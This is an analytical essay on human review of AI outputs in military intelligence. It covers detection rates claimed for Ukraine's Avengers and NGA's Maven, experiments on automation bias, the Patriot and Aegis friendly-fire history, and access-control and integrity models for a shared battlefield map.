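The ministry has kept the 70% figure for Avengers while changing the description of what it measures. At first it referred to vehicles and equipment in video streams. In October 2025 the defence minister at the time, Denys Shmyhal, spoke of 70% accuracy in detecting "unique equipment units" and said that night detection was still in development, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). By August 2026 the ministry was claiming that the system detected 70% of all enemy targets and worked by day and by night, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The training data described there also cover infantry and aerial targets. Soldiers at night are harder to find than tanks in daylight, so if the figure really stayed at 70% as the task grew, the detector improved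 a lot. The ministry may simply have repeated an old number, though.

The word "unique" also affects what the detection rate means. A vehicle can appear in hundreds of frames, and if the ministry counts each vehicle once, detecting it in one frame is presumably enough for a success. That measure is sensible for a map, but a crew that gets only a brief look at a vehicle should expect a lower rate.

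The 70% is a share of the vehicles visible in processed video, according to the Modern War Institute article, so it excludes vehicles that the cameras can't see. If only half of the vehicles in an area are visible, the detector finds 35% of all the vehicles there, and the checker in the example would leave about 33% on the map. The detector also misses vehicles in video that it doesn't process. The ministry says that it processes more than 100,000 streams a month, but it counted more than 75,000 streams a day in DELTA as a whole. If the two counts are comparable, the detector processes fewer than one stream in twenty.

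The 2024 figures for Maven, about 60% correct against 84% for human analysts, are out of date, since engineers have had two years to change the models. In May 2025 Whitworth reported that the delay before a model produces its detections had fallen by 80% in a year, and he called speed the best measure of the year's progress. But a faster detector can be wrong just as often. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes its part of Maven as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy" but gives no number, so neither statement can replace the 2024 figures.

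The older figures still show how much accuracy can depend on the weather. If fewer than 30% of identifications are correct in cloud, a unit that releases them unchecked puts more than 70 errors on the map for every 100 identifications. Releasing them unchecked might be tolerable on a clear day with a better model. A review policy should therefore specify the conditions in which it applies, and staff should return to checking everything when those conditions change.

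### Matching the policy to the risk

Ukraine's Defence AI Centre treats automation as a question of risk. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy*, its head, Danylo Tsvyok, gave the example of a gun turret that recognises objects by itself. He said the turret can operate alone if the enemy is coming from a known direction and no friendly forces are in the area. Where civilians may be present, the risk has to be managed, and the centre currently leaves the final decision to a person. Tsvyok was talking about weapons, but the reasoning also works for intelligence outputs. Its weakness is that someone has to establish that the area is clear of friendly forces and civilians, and that judgement can go out of date.

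Checking every output is appropriate when the outputs could lead directly to an attack, because nobody can undo a strike. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies even when confidence scores are high. If time runs out before the check is finished, the unit should hold fire, even though it may lose the target.

Some warnings should go out before a person checks them. When software detects an approaching drone, a false alarm sends troops to a shelter for a few minutes, while a delay can kill them. But a person should check first when NGA finds signs of unusual activity in satellite imagery, because a false report about another country's missile forces could lead a government to move its own.

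For outputs with less at stake, staff can work out a threshold. Let p be the measured chance that an alert is correct. The checker rejects a share r of false alerts and, by mistake, a share w of true ones. L is the loss from releasing a false alert, M is the loss from rejecting a true one, and C is the cost of the check, including the delay. The check is worth making when:

(1 − p) × r × L > C + p × w × M

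Suppose a false entry sends a reconnaissance drone on a wasted 20-minute flight, and rejecting a true entry also wastes 20 minutes because a crew has to find the vehicle again. The check takes one minute, and the checker is as good as in the earlier example. The two sides are then equal at p ≈ 89%, so staff should check alerts below that level and can release the rest. If a false entry were 100 times as harmful, the threshold would rise to about 99.9%. Engineers would need about 3,000 checked alerts from similar conditions without an error to show that a detector is that reliable, and few units will have them. Many people would also refuse to express a civilian's death in minutes of flying time, which is another reason to check every possible target whatever its score.

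The chance used in the formula has to be measured, rather than taken from the model's own score. Military Times describes an overconfident Air Force model. If staff had released every alert that it scored above 85%, its typical alerts would have skipped the human check, and about three-quarters of them would have been wrong.

Checking a random sample of outputs shows how often the system errs, but it catches only the errors that fall in the sample. If a checker examines 200 randomly chosen alerts and finds 160 correct, the true precision probably lies between about 74% and 86%. That may be enough to show that a new model version is worse than the old one. However, if the checker examines only one alert in ten, a bus marked as a troop carrier has a 90% chance of going unchecked. Sampling therefore suits large sets of outputs in which a single error does little harm, such as daily counts of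 lorries at a depot. The sample should include images taken at night and in bad weather. It should also include some images without alerts, since only these can reveal what the system missed.

A map entry can be reversed only until someone acts on it, which weakens the argument that entries can be released early because they are easy to correct. CSIS reports that DELTA never deletes data, so users can follow how an entry has changed. But a crew that has already launched a drone may not see the correction, and an ally who copied the coordinates into another system won't see it in DELTA. One compromise is to let a new entry trigger another look immediately but keep it out of the list of possible targets until a person has checked it.

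### Machine-only release and NGA's label

NGA already sends out some products that no person has touched. In 2025 it began labelling them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, which covers a talk by Whitworth. The label is part of a template around the product. Software automatically fills in a matrix in the template that shows whether a machine analysed the image or sent out the product. NGA declined to publish a picture of the template or its full text.

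Whitworth said that combatant commanders, the secretary of defence and the president needed the information. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely. He also called the products 100% machine-generated, which doesn't quite fit a matrix that separates analysis from distribution. An analyst's report that a machine only sends out is much less risky than a machine's own identification of a missile launcher, so readers need to know which they have.

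His case for the label was that readers who know about the machine's role can judge the risk and ask more questions. The alternatives also have drawbacks, since NGA would either delay detections until an analyst was free or, worse, release them looking like an analyst's work. People also make mistakes. Whitworth said in his 2025 keynote that NGA's maritime safety office makes 35% fewer data-entry errors with automated message processing. That supports automating data entry, but it is weak evidence for letting a machine identify weapons on its own.

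NGA also checks models before it relies on their outputs. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, the agency's accreditation pilot covers accuracy, precision, location errors and, above all, distinction, the ability to tell combatants from civilians. By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one of them used in its part of Maven. Accreditation gives NGA a reason to release outputs without checking each one, if the tests included the region and weather in which the model is now used.

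The label leaves the check to the reader, who is usually less able than the agency to do it. A president is not going to compare a satellite image with last week's. If he asks whether the identification is right, an analyst has to do the check that the agency skipped, with less time. The label shows how NGA made the product, but nothing in Whitworth's description suggests that it includes an error rate. A commander would learn more from a label such as "correct in 90% of tests in clear weather, image six hours old". Staff may also copy the coordinates into another system without the warning.

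The warning will probably lose force as machine-produced work becomes common. An official said in Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* that between 85% and 90% of the contracts in Luno, NGA's programme for buying commercial analysis, use some form of AI. If nearly every product has a label, readers have little reason to treat any one more cautiously than the rest. The matrix could help if readers look at it.

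Whitworth said that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. This would limit machine-only release to less dangerous subjects. But he did not state this check as a rule, and readers in those fields make some of the most dangerous decisions.

It is unclear whether NGA still uses the label in the same form in 2026. Defense Daily's *NGA Director Focused On AI Support for Mission, Transformation, And Workforce* reports that the agency's new director, Lieutenant General Michelle Bredenkamp, presented a plan built around AI in May. Rear Admiral Baker's remarks in June, reported by MeriTalk, concern the ordinary route, which includes an analyst. They do not establish whether other products still leave the agency without a person handling them.

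## How well people catch machine errors

A checker who rejects 90% of false alerts makes a detector's output much more trustworthy, but a unit can't assume its own checkers do that well. In experiments, how well people catch machine errors depends on their training, how often the machine is wrong, and what they can see for themselves.

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alert. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects a correct output in favour of their own judgement. Few participants in this research were serving intelligence analysts. Most were members of the public, and the closest substitutes for analysts were military cadets, airport screeners and doctors.

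### Aircraft identification by the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's, using a guide to features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

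Participants always answered first. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described the teammate either as extensively tested and trained or as "still undergoing testing".

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing.

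Reliance on the AI also varied with what people knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers on AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They suggest that people who know a little about a technology are overconfident about it, and learn its limits as they learn more.

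The upper end of that curve is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The peak is also close to the average participant, so "a little knowledge" describes most people. A short briefing on AI might therefore make some newcomers rely on it more, though the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

Switching was sometimes reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. Someone who has just learned that they are bad at a task has good reason to take advice from a well-tested adviser, and people with better practice scores did switch less. Among participants with weak scores, switches prompted by AI advice led to the right answer about half the time for those with little AI background and nearly 70% of the time for those with a lot.

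### The same test with West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves.

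| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds, including rounds where the advice was correct. The last row is more useful to someone designing a check, because it covers only wrong advice and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By that estimate, the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve and the public nearly one in five.

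The high figures for rejecting correct advice probably include many rounds in which the cadet rejected nothing. According to the paper, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer. However, four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, and each cadet had five easier rounds, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

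It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the public sample and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Military training may have helped, but the researchers acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task stayed the same, but people's ideas about AI may well have changed. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit, and none was responsible for a real target.

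Machine errors can mislead even trained professionals. In a medical experiment, resident doctors' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms fell from 57% to 48% when the computer's interpretation was wrong.

### When errors are rare

Half of the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, but a checker who works with a good detector may see only a few errors in a shift. People are bad at finding things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a laboratory search by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When Wolfe's group used X-ray images of baggage, the miss rate rose from 20% to 46% as the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 2%.

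Those participants were not professionals, but Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that newly trained screeners also miss rare targets. Targets are rarer in real screening than in most laboratory tests. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of cases with a target well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

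Part of the reason is that people stop searching sooner. When the answer is nearly always "nothing there", they give it faster and are still usually right. Attention also drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 members of the public and concluded that wandering attention accounts for most of the misses. That would be encouraging, because a unit can shorten shifts and rotate tasks more easily than it can change how people search.

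The effect is strongest for the rarest objects. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 only 27% of the time but found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An analyst who has looked at thousands of military lorries may similarly miss the one school bus.

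People also miss rare threats on video. In a Carnegie Mellon University simulation of surveillance with several cameras, participants missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, and 25% when there were 25 threats. Most of the events they missed were obvious, such as someone brandishing a knife.

These results apply directly to people searching raw imagery for objects the detector missed. They apply less directly to people reviewing alerts, because the detector's box already shows them where to look and the rare event is a false alert. Still, some evidence suggests that the effect carries over. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

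Better detectors are still worth having. Suppose the miss rates from the baggage images also held for alerts. If half of 1,000 alerts were false, the checker would miss 20% of the 500 false ones and leave 100 errors. If only 2% were false, the checker would miss 46% of the 20 and leave about nine. The second system is far safer, but its manager can rely less on the checker, who would catch only 54% of the false alerts instead of 80%.

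### Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces had decades of experience with this problem before they adopted modern AI. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that detect aircraft and missiles by radar, identify them and fire interceptors. Crews can identify threats themselves, let the system identify threats for them to engage, or let it fire on its own unless someone intervenes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services used these similar systems.

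The Army trusted the automation in its Patriot missile system, partly because of the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a crew facing a ballistic missile has little time to decide. Critics said that training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Human confirmation provided little protection when training and doctrine had taught crews to trust the system.

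The Navy relied more on its crews. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track on an Aegis ship, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for distinguishing friend from foe might be faulty. Three years earlier, in 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

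The comparison makes a good case that organisations influence how much people rely on a machine, but it can't show which approach is safer. It covers only a handful of accidents and doesn't count the times a crew correctly accepted or overruled the system. The warning in the Navy's manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

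Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a different explanation for several military accidents, including the *Vincennes* shootdown and the Patriot incidents of 2003. It argues that poor communication between users and contractors during software development contributed to them. Ding illustrates this with an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect operators to run the computer that long. More sceptical operators would not have corrected that fault. Both explanations can hold, since a crew that trusts its screen is more vulnerable to developers' mistakes.

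### Time, evidence, wording and blame

Time pressure is the most obvious reason for accepting a wrong output, but the aircraft experiment didn't isolate its effect. Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers on AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so either could have caused the increase. The *Vincennes* case also suggests that pressure may sometimes lead people to see what they already expect, in that case an Iranian attack, rather than defer to the machine.

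Lack of access to the evidence is a separate problem. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three features that distinguished the aircraft was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice however careful they were. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias for this reason. On a real staff, more vigilance training won't help an officer who sees only a grid reference and a label, but a link to the image might.

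The wording of generated text may itself persuade readers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. This suggests that fluent text can change opinions, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of fluency, which would require showing people the same error in both polished and clumsy prose.

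In a test described in the same paper, a warning about AI reduced people's general trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of specific false content on their reasoning. This suggests that readers who see a disclosure such as NGA's "machine-generated" label may accept that AI makes mistakes and still believe a specific error. Errors in text are also harder to count than errors about aircraft. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct, so a reader can be right to accept part of it.

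Blame for delay may matter as much as any of these, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and engage early, and a crew that hesitated risked letting a missile through. In the aircraft experiments, nobody suffered for being slow. Psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make officers more willing to wait. But that leniency may not extend to an officer whose job is to stop an incoming attack. A useful experiment would penalise some participants for late answers and others for wrong ones, then compare how often each group accepted bad advice.

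### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If people form an opinion before they see the machine's output, they have something to compare it with. The best evidence for this comes from medical imaging, where software marks possible lesions on a scan. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites research suggesting that people rely too heavily on such marks, especially when the marks appear with the image rather than after the clinician has made an initial decision.

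Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice does not remove automation bias. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and the young members of the public still followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they did not measure the effect of judging first.

The method is also slow, and it can't work fully when a detector chooses which images people open, because the choice reveals that the software found something. A practical version would show the image but hide the detector's label and box. For example, the analyst might write "lorry, probably civilian" before the screen shows that the detector classified the object as a missile launcher. This is worth the extra time for possible targets, where the disagreement is valuable information, but not for routine vehicle counts.

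### A second checker

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether two people catch more errors than one. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and having two people search together did not improve detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. But Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips (2021) found in *Double reading reduces miss errors in low prevalence search* that people missed fewer rare targets when two of them read the same images.

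The difference may come from how independently the two people worked. If each checker misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 9% of errors. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because a decoy that fools one analyst will often fool another. The benefit can disappear if the second checker sees the first one's verdict and agrees with it, or if each assumes the other is looking carefully. The second checker should therefore receive the image without the first one's answer. That doubles the staff time, so most units could do this only for outputs that might lead to an attack.

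### Displayed uncertainty and explanations

The aircraft experiments come close to testing whether telling people how reliable a machine is helps them decide when to doubt it. The instructions described some advisers as well tested and others as unfinished. Horowitz and Kahn found that describing an AI as well tested raised switching in response to its advice by less than two percentage points. The description had a larger effect on cadets, who switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an unfinished one, whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

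The experiment assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so an adviser with the better description was no more likely to be right. This weakens Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's interpretation of the result as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Relying on the description would be sensible if it were accurate, but dangerous if it were false, like the inflated scores of the Air Force's experimental targeting model. Most detectors display a score that changes from one item to the next, which neither experiment tested.

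Explanations have a mixed record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites work in which explanations reduced overreliance. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's written analysis to an AI recommendation did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the recommendation, whether the analysis appeared all at once or piece by piece. More worryingly, clinicians were 9.1 percentage points less accurate with a biased diagnostic model than without it, even when the model explained its answers.

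An explanation probably helps when it makes the evidence quicker to check. If it reads "Gun barrel visible at the left edge of the frame at 14:10", the analyst can look there and see whether the claim is right. A paragraph about why Russian units tend to hide howitzers in orchards gives the analyst another argument for the label but nothing to check it against, even though it sounds just as helpful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage independent verification, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

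### Planted test errors

A supervisor can make errors less rare by planting some. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the airport screeners also benefited. They worked through several sets of images with few banned objects, then one with many, then another with few. They spotted a larger share of the objects in the set with many, and the improvement lasted into the final set.

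The bursts that brought this improvement also increased false alarms. For someone checking machine alerts, the equivalent is rejecting more correct ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which examines planted targets, describes the rare-target effect as difficult to reduce.

Planted errors should also resemble the rare errors that would do the most harm. In another of Wolfe's experiments, half of the images contained a target, but some types of target were rarer than others. People missed 11% of the common type, 25% of a rarer one and 52% of the type that appeared in only 1% of images. If a supervisor plants only shadows labelled as tanks, checkers will get better at spotting shadows but may still overlook a clinic that the map lists as a barracks.

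They also shouldn't reach the live map, where another unit might attack them. A short practice session at the start of a shift would avoid that risk and could use old imagery with known answers. The airport results suggest the benefit would last for at least part of the shift, but nobody should assume it lasts all day. The same items can also measure how well checkers perform, but that requires a more careful sampling plan.

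### Rejecting correct outputs, and the comparison with people working alone

Any remedy that makes people more sceptical can also make them reject good information. The machine on the *Vincennes* was right, and the crew would have held fire if they had accepted its output. The cadet results suggest that accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice don't simply trade off against each other, although the inflated measure of rejection limits what they can show. A low rate of agreement with the machine isn't evidence of good checking, because a good checker also accepts correct advice.

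The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate for a choice between two answers. Let a be the person's accuracy alone and m the machine's. When the two disagree, the person follows a share g of the machine's correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's:

accuracy with advice = a − a × (1 − m) × f + (1 − a) × m × g

The table uses 84% for the person, the 2024 figure for human analysts, and either 60% or 90% for the machine.

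| Machine's accuracy | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 10% | 50% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 85.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90.4% |

An analyst who follows advice indiscriminately becomes less accurate with the weaker machine, but one who can tell good advice from bad improves slightly even with a machine much less accurate than the analyst. Always following the better machine's advice would give 90% accuracy, so the selective analyst adds only 0.4 percentage points.

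Defenders of these systems can reasonably argue that the fair comparison is with people working alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. An army that rejects a detector because checkers miss some of its mistakes may go back to analysts who miss more. To settle the question for a particular system, a unit would have to give similar analysts the same images and the same time, with and without the machine. The aircraft experiments can't provide this comparison, because the advice in them was wrong half the time by design.

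Comparing error rates also leaves out volume. Suppose analysts working alone identify 50 objects a day with 84% accuracy, so eight identifications are wrong. With a machine, they identify 1,000 a day with 90% accuracy, so 100 are wrong. Each identification is more reliable, but there are over twelve times as many mistakes. For a map that troops use to avoid danger, the additional correct entries may easily justify those mistakes. But if every entry is a possible target, the mistakes put more people at risk even though the error rate is lower.

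## Setting access by user group

Because checkers miss some errors, it matters who can put an entry on the map in the first place and who can mark it as checked. Administrators settle both questions when they set up access tiers. A workable order for the job is:

1. List the groups of users by what they do. Rank is a poor guide, since a colonel in logistics rarely needs an informant's name.
2. List the layers, and split a layer wherever two groups need different parts of it.
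3. For each group and layer, decide whether the group may read, add, confirm or administer. Start with a blank table and grant only what the job requires.
4. Add conditions of place, mission and time.
5. Decide how each permission ends, and who can end it at three in the morning.

Splitting the layers takes the most care. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by the research organisation MITRE for the US Air Force, warns that the software has to control access as finely as the policy does. If a rule covers part of a file but the software can only lock the whole file, nobody can enforce the rule. If a record on a military map holds both the coordinates and the informant's name, administrators have to show an ally both or neither.

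MITRE also sets three conditions for the reference monitor, the part of a system that allows or denies each request. Every request must pass through it, nobody may tamper with it, and its builders must be able to prove that it follows the policy. Soldiers bypass the monitor whenever they send a screenshot of the map to a private chat, because the system's permissions don't apply to the people who receive it.

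### One request under two kinds of control

Role-based access control assigns permissions to a job function, and whoever holds the job gets them. Attribute-based access control grants or denies each request based on facts about the user, the data and the situation.

Suppose that at 02:10 an imagery analyst in one brigade asks to open the source drone video for a map entry nine kilometres inside the neighbouring brigade's sector.

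Under role-based control, the software opens a drone video for an imagery analyst because her role permits her to view it. Her location and the time of day don't affect the decision.

Under attribute-based control, the software checks several conditions. The user must be an imagery analyst, be on shift, be using an army-managed device, and have a mission that covers the place in the video. The analyst meets the first three conditions, but her mission covers only her own sector, so the software refuses. If the duty officer adds the neighbouring sector to her mission for six hours, the same request succeeds at 02:20. It fails again the next morning because the permission has expired, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

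Attribute-based control fits this case better, but it depends on someone keeping the facts up to date. If the duty officer forgets to record a change of shift, an analyst can lose access to the video during a fight. An analyst who has moved to another unit may keep her access because the old mission is still on file. Simple questions such as "Who can confirm entries?" are also harder to answer, since the answer can change hourly.

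Administrators can make roles more precise by dividing them, but the number of roles grows quickly. Six jobs in ten brigades with three levels of sensitivity would need 180 roles. A sensible compromise is to let the role set the most a person can do and the attributes narrow it. The power to confirm entries or administer accounts should always depend on a role, because a commander needs to know exactly who has it.

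### Why secrecy rules don't keep a record accurate

Two formal models of access control from the 1970s give every user and every item a level. The Bell-LaPadula model, which began with *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), protects secrecy. Kenneth Biba reversed its rules in a 1977 MITRE report to protect integrity, which means preventing improper changes.

| Model | A user may read | A user may write to |
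|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula, with levels of secrecy | Items at or below the user's level | Items at or above the user's level |
| Biba's strict version, with levels of integrity | Items at or above the user's level | Items at or below the user's level |

Bell–LaPadula bans both reading up and writing down, so information can move only upwards. The ban on writing down is less obvious than the ban on reading up, which most people expect from a secrecy rule. It prevents a person, or a malicious program running under that person's account, from copying top secret material into a file that less trusted users can open.

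Intelligence staffs can't work with those rules alone. An analyst who has read an informant's top secret report couldn't put its coordinates on a drone crew's map, even if that was the purpose of the report. The system needs an exception, such as letting a release officer remove references to the source and pass the rest down.

Bell–LaPadula does not fully protect the accuracy of records, because it lets users write to records classified above their clearance. Suppose an enemy soldier captures a drone crew's tablet while it is still logged in. The rules stop him from reading the commander's secret record of bridges, but they let him change "intact" to "destroyed" in it. The commander then sends a column on a long detour, even though the software has enforced every secrecy rule. Biba's rules block the change because the crew's account has a lower integrity level than the record.

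MITRE gives a similar example of a database of transport routes. Many users need to read it for routine purposes, but logistics staff depend on it in a national emergency. A single level cannot let nearly everyone read the database while letting very few people change it. MITRE adds that malicious changes to crucial information can matter more than its disclosure.

Ray (2018) explains in a computer security course that using a single label for both secrecy and integrity imposes conflicting limits. The secrecy model allows reading only at or below the user's level, and the integrity model only at or above it, so users can read and write only at exactly their own level. Ray proposes giving each user and item two independent labels. A civilian's message might then have low secrecy and low integrity, while a published map of minefields has low secrecy and high integrity.

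### Letting checkers read material they can't trust

The strict version of Biba's model bars a trusted user from reading less trusted material, to keep bad data from influencing good records. This is a serious drawback for intelligence work, because a checker with a high integrity level couldn't open a civilian's message that she has to check.

MITRE describes two alternatives. Under the low-water-mark policy, users can read anything, but their own level falls to that of the least trusted item they have read. A checker who opened one anonymous message could not change confirmed entries until someone reset her session. Under the ring policy, users can read anything and keep their level, but they can change only items at or below it, and they are responsible for judging what they read. The ring policy most closely matches what checkers do, and it depends on how well they check.

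The report also contains an idea that would suit software that combines sources. Instead of blocking anything, the system records the lowest integrity level of any information that could have influenced an item. Suppose unchecked messages have level 1, observations by trained crews level 2 and confirmed entries level 3. A trusted analyst writes a summary from two confirmed entries and one unchecked message:

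level of the summary = min(3, 3, 1) = 1

The reader can see that something unchecked went into the summary, even if the summary looks polished. But if the software marks whole reports, nearly everything will soon be at level 1, because most large reports contain at least one weak source. MITRE saw the same problem with a related policy. Marking individual claims would keep the label useful if the software records which sources support each claim.

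Integrity levels can only preserve what trusted people enter. MITRE assumed that people the government trusts with secrets are unlikely to make malicious changes, which is plausible but doesn't cover honest mistakes or pressure from superiors. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, has acknowledged that he sometimes receives false reports from the front, according to Gwara Media's *Syrskyi admits that he sometimes receives false reports from frontline*. The units that sent those reports were presumably authorized to do so. Syrskyi compares such reports with other sources, including the war tracker DeepState.

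President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russia manipulates information from DELTA to make Ukraine's partners think its troops are losing ground where they are holding their positions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances*. If he is right, stricter limits on who can read the map would not have solved this integrity problem, because the information reaching the partners was false.

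### Separation of duties

In 1987, Clark and Wilson drew on commercial practice, where businesses must protect records from their own authorised staff, to argue that ordering users and data by level isn't enough to protect integrity. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes their complaint that earlier work had favoured confidentiality to meet defence needs. Their policy relied on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which let users change data only through approved procedures. For example, a bank clerk can record a payment but can't type in a new balance.

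For a military map, separation of duties means that the person who enters an item can't also confirm it. The rule should apply to each item rather than each person, so that two checkers on the same shift can confirm each other's entries. Otherwise, a unit would have to split its staff into people who only enter items and people who only confirm them, and few units have enough people for that.

Machine outputs complicate the rule because the machine has already made the first entry. When a detector labels an object "vehicle" and a checker accepts the label, entry and approval remain separate. But if the checker changes the label to "howitzer", she has made an entry of her own that nobody else has checked. The same problem arises when an analyst rewrites a generated summary and then approves his own wording.

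Requiring a second person for every correction would discourage people from making corrections. A reasonable compromise is to require a second person only when the change makes an attack more likely or removes a danger from the map. Changing "howitzer" to "unknown vehicle" could then take effect immediately, while changing "civilian lorry" to "military lorry" would wait for a second person. If only one checker is on duty, the entry can stay on the map as unconfirmed, and the commander can still send a drone to look at it.

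Using a second AI model as the checker doesn't satisfy the rule, because it may share training data with the first and nobody can hold it accountable for its decision. A button that confirms fifty proposals at once also defeats the purpose, because the checker can click it without examining each one. The software should disable that button for anything that could become a target.

### A permission table for an invented system

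The table below applies these rules to an invented brigade system. R means read, A means add, C means confirm and M means administer. A dash means no access.

| Group | Incoming reports | Video and images | Map entries | Written assessments | Source identities | Friendly positions and orders | Accounts and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian reporter | A | – | – | – | – | – | – |
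| Sensor crew | – | R, A | R, A | – | – | R, A | – |
| Checker | R | R | R, A, C | – | – | – | – |
| Analyst | R | R | R, A | R, A, C | R, A | R | – |
| Commander | – | R | R, A | R | – | R, A | – |
| Ally | – | R | R, A | R | – | – | – |
| Administrator | – | – | – | – | – | – | R, M |
| Software supplier | – | – | – | – | – | – | A |
| AI model | R | R | R, A | A | – | – | – |

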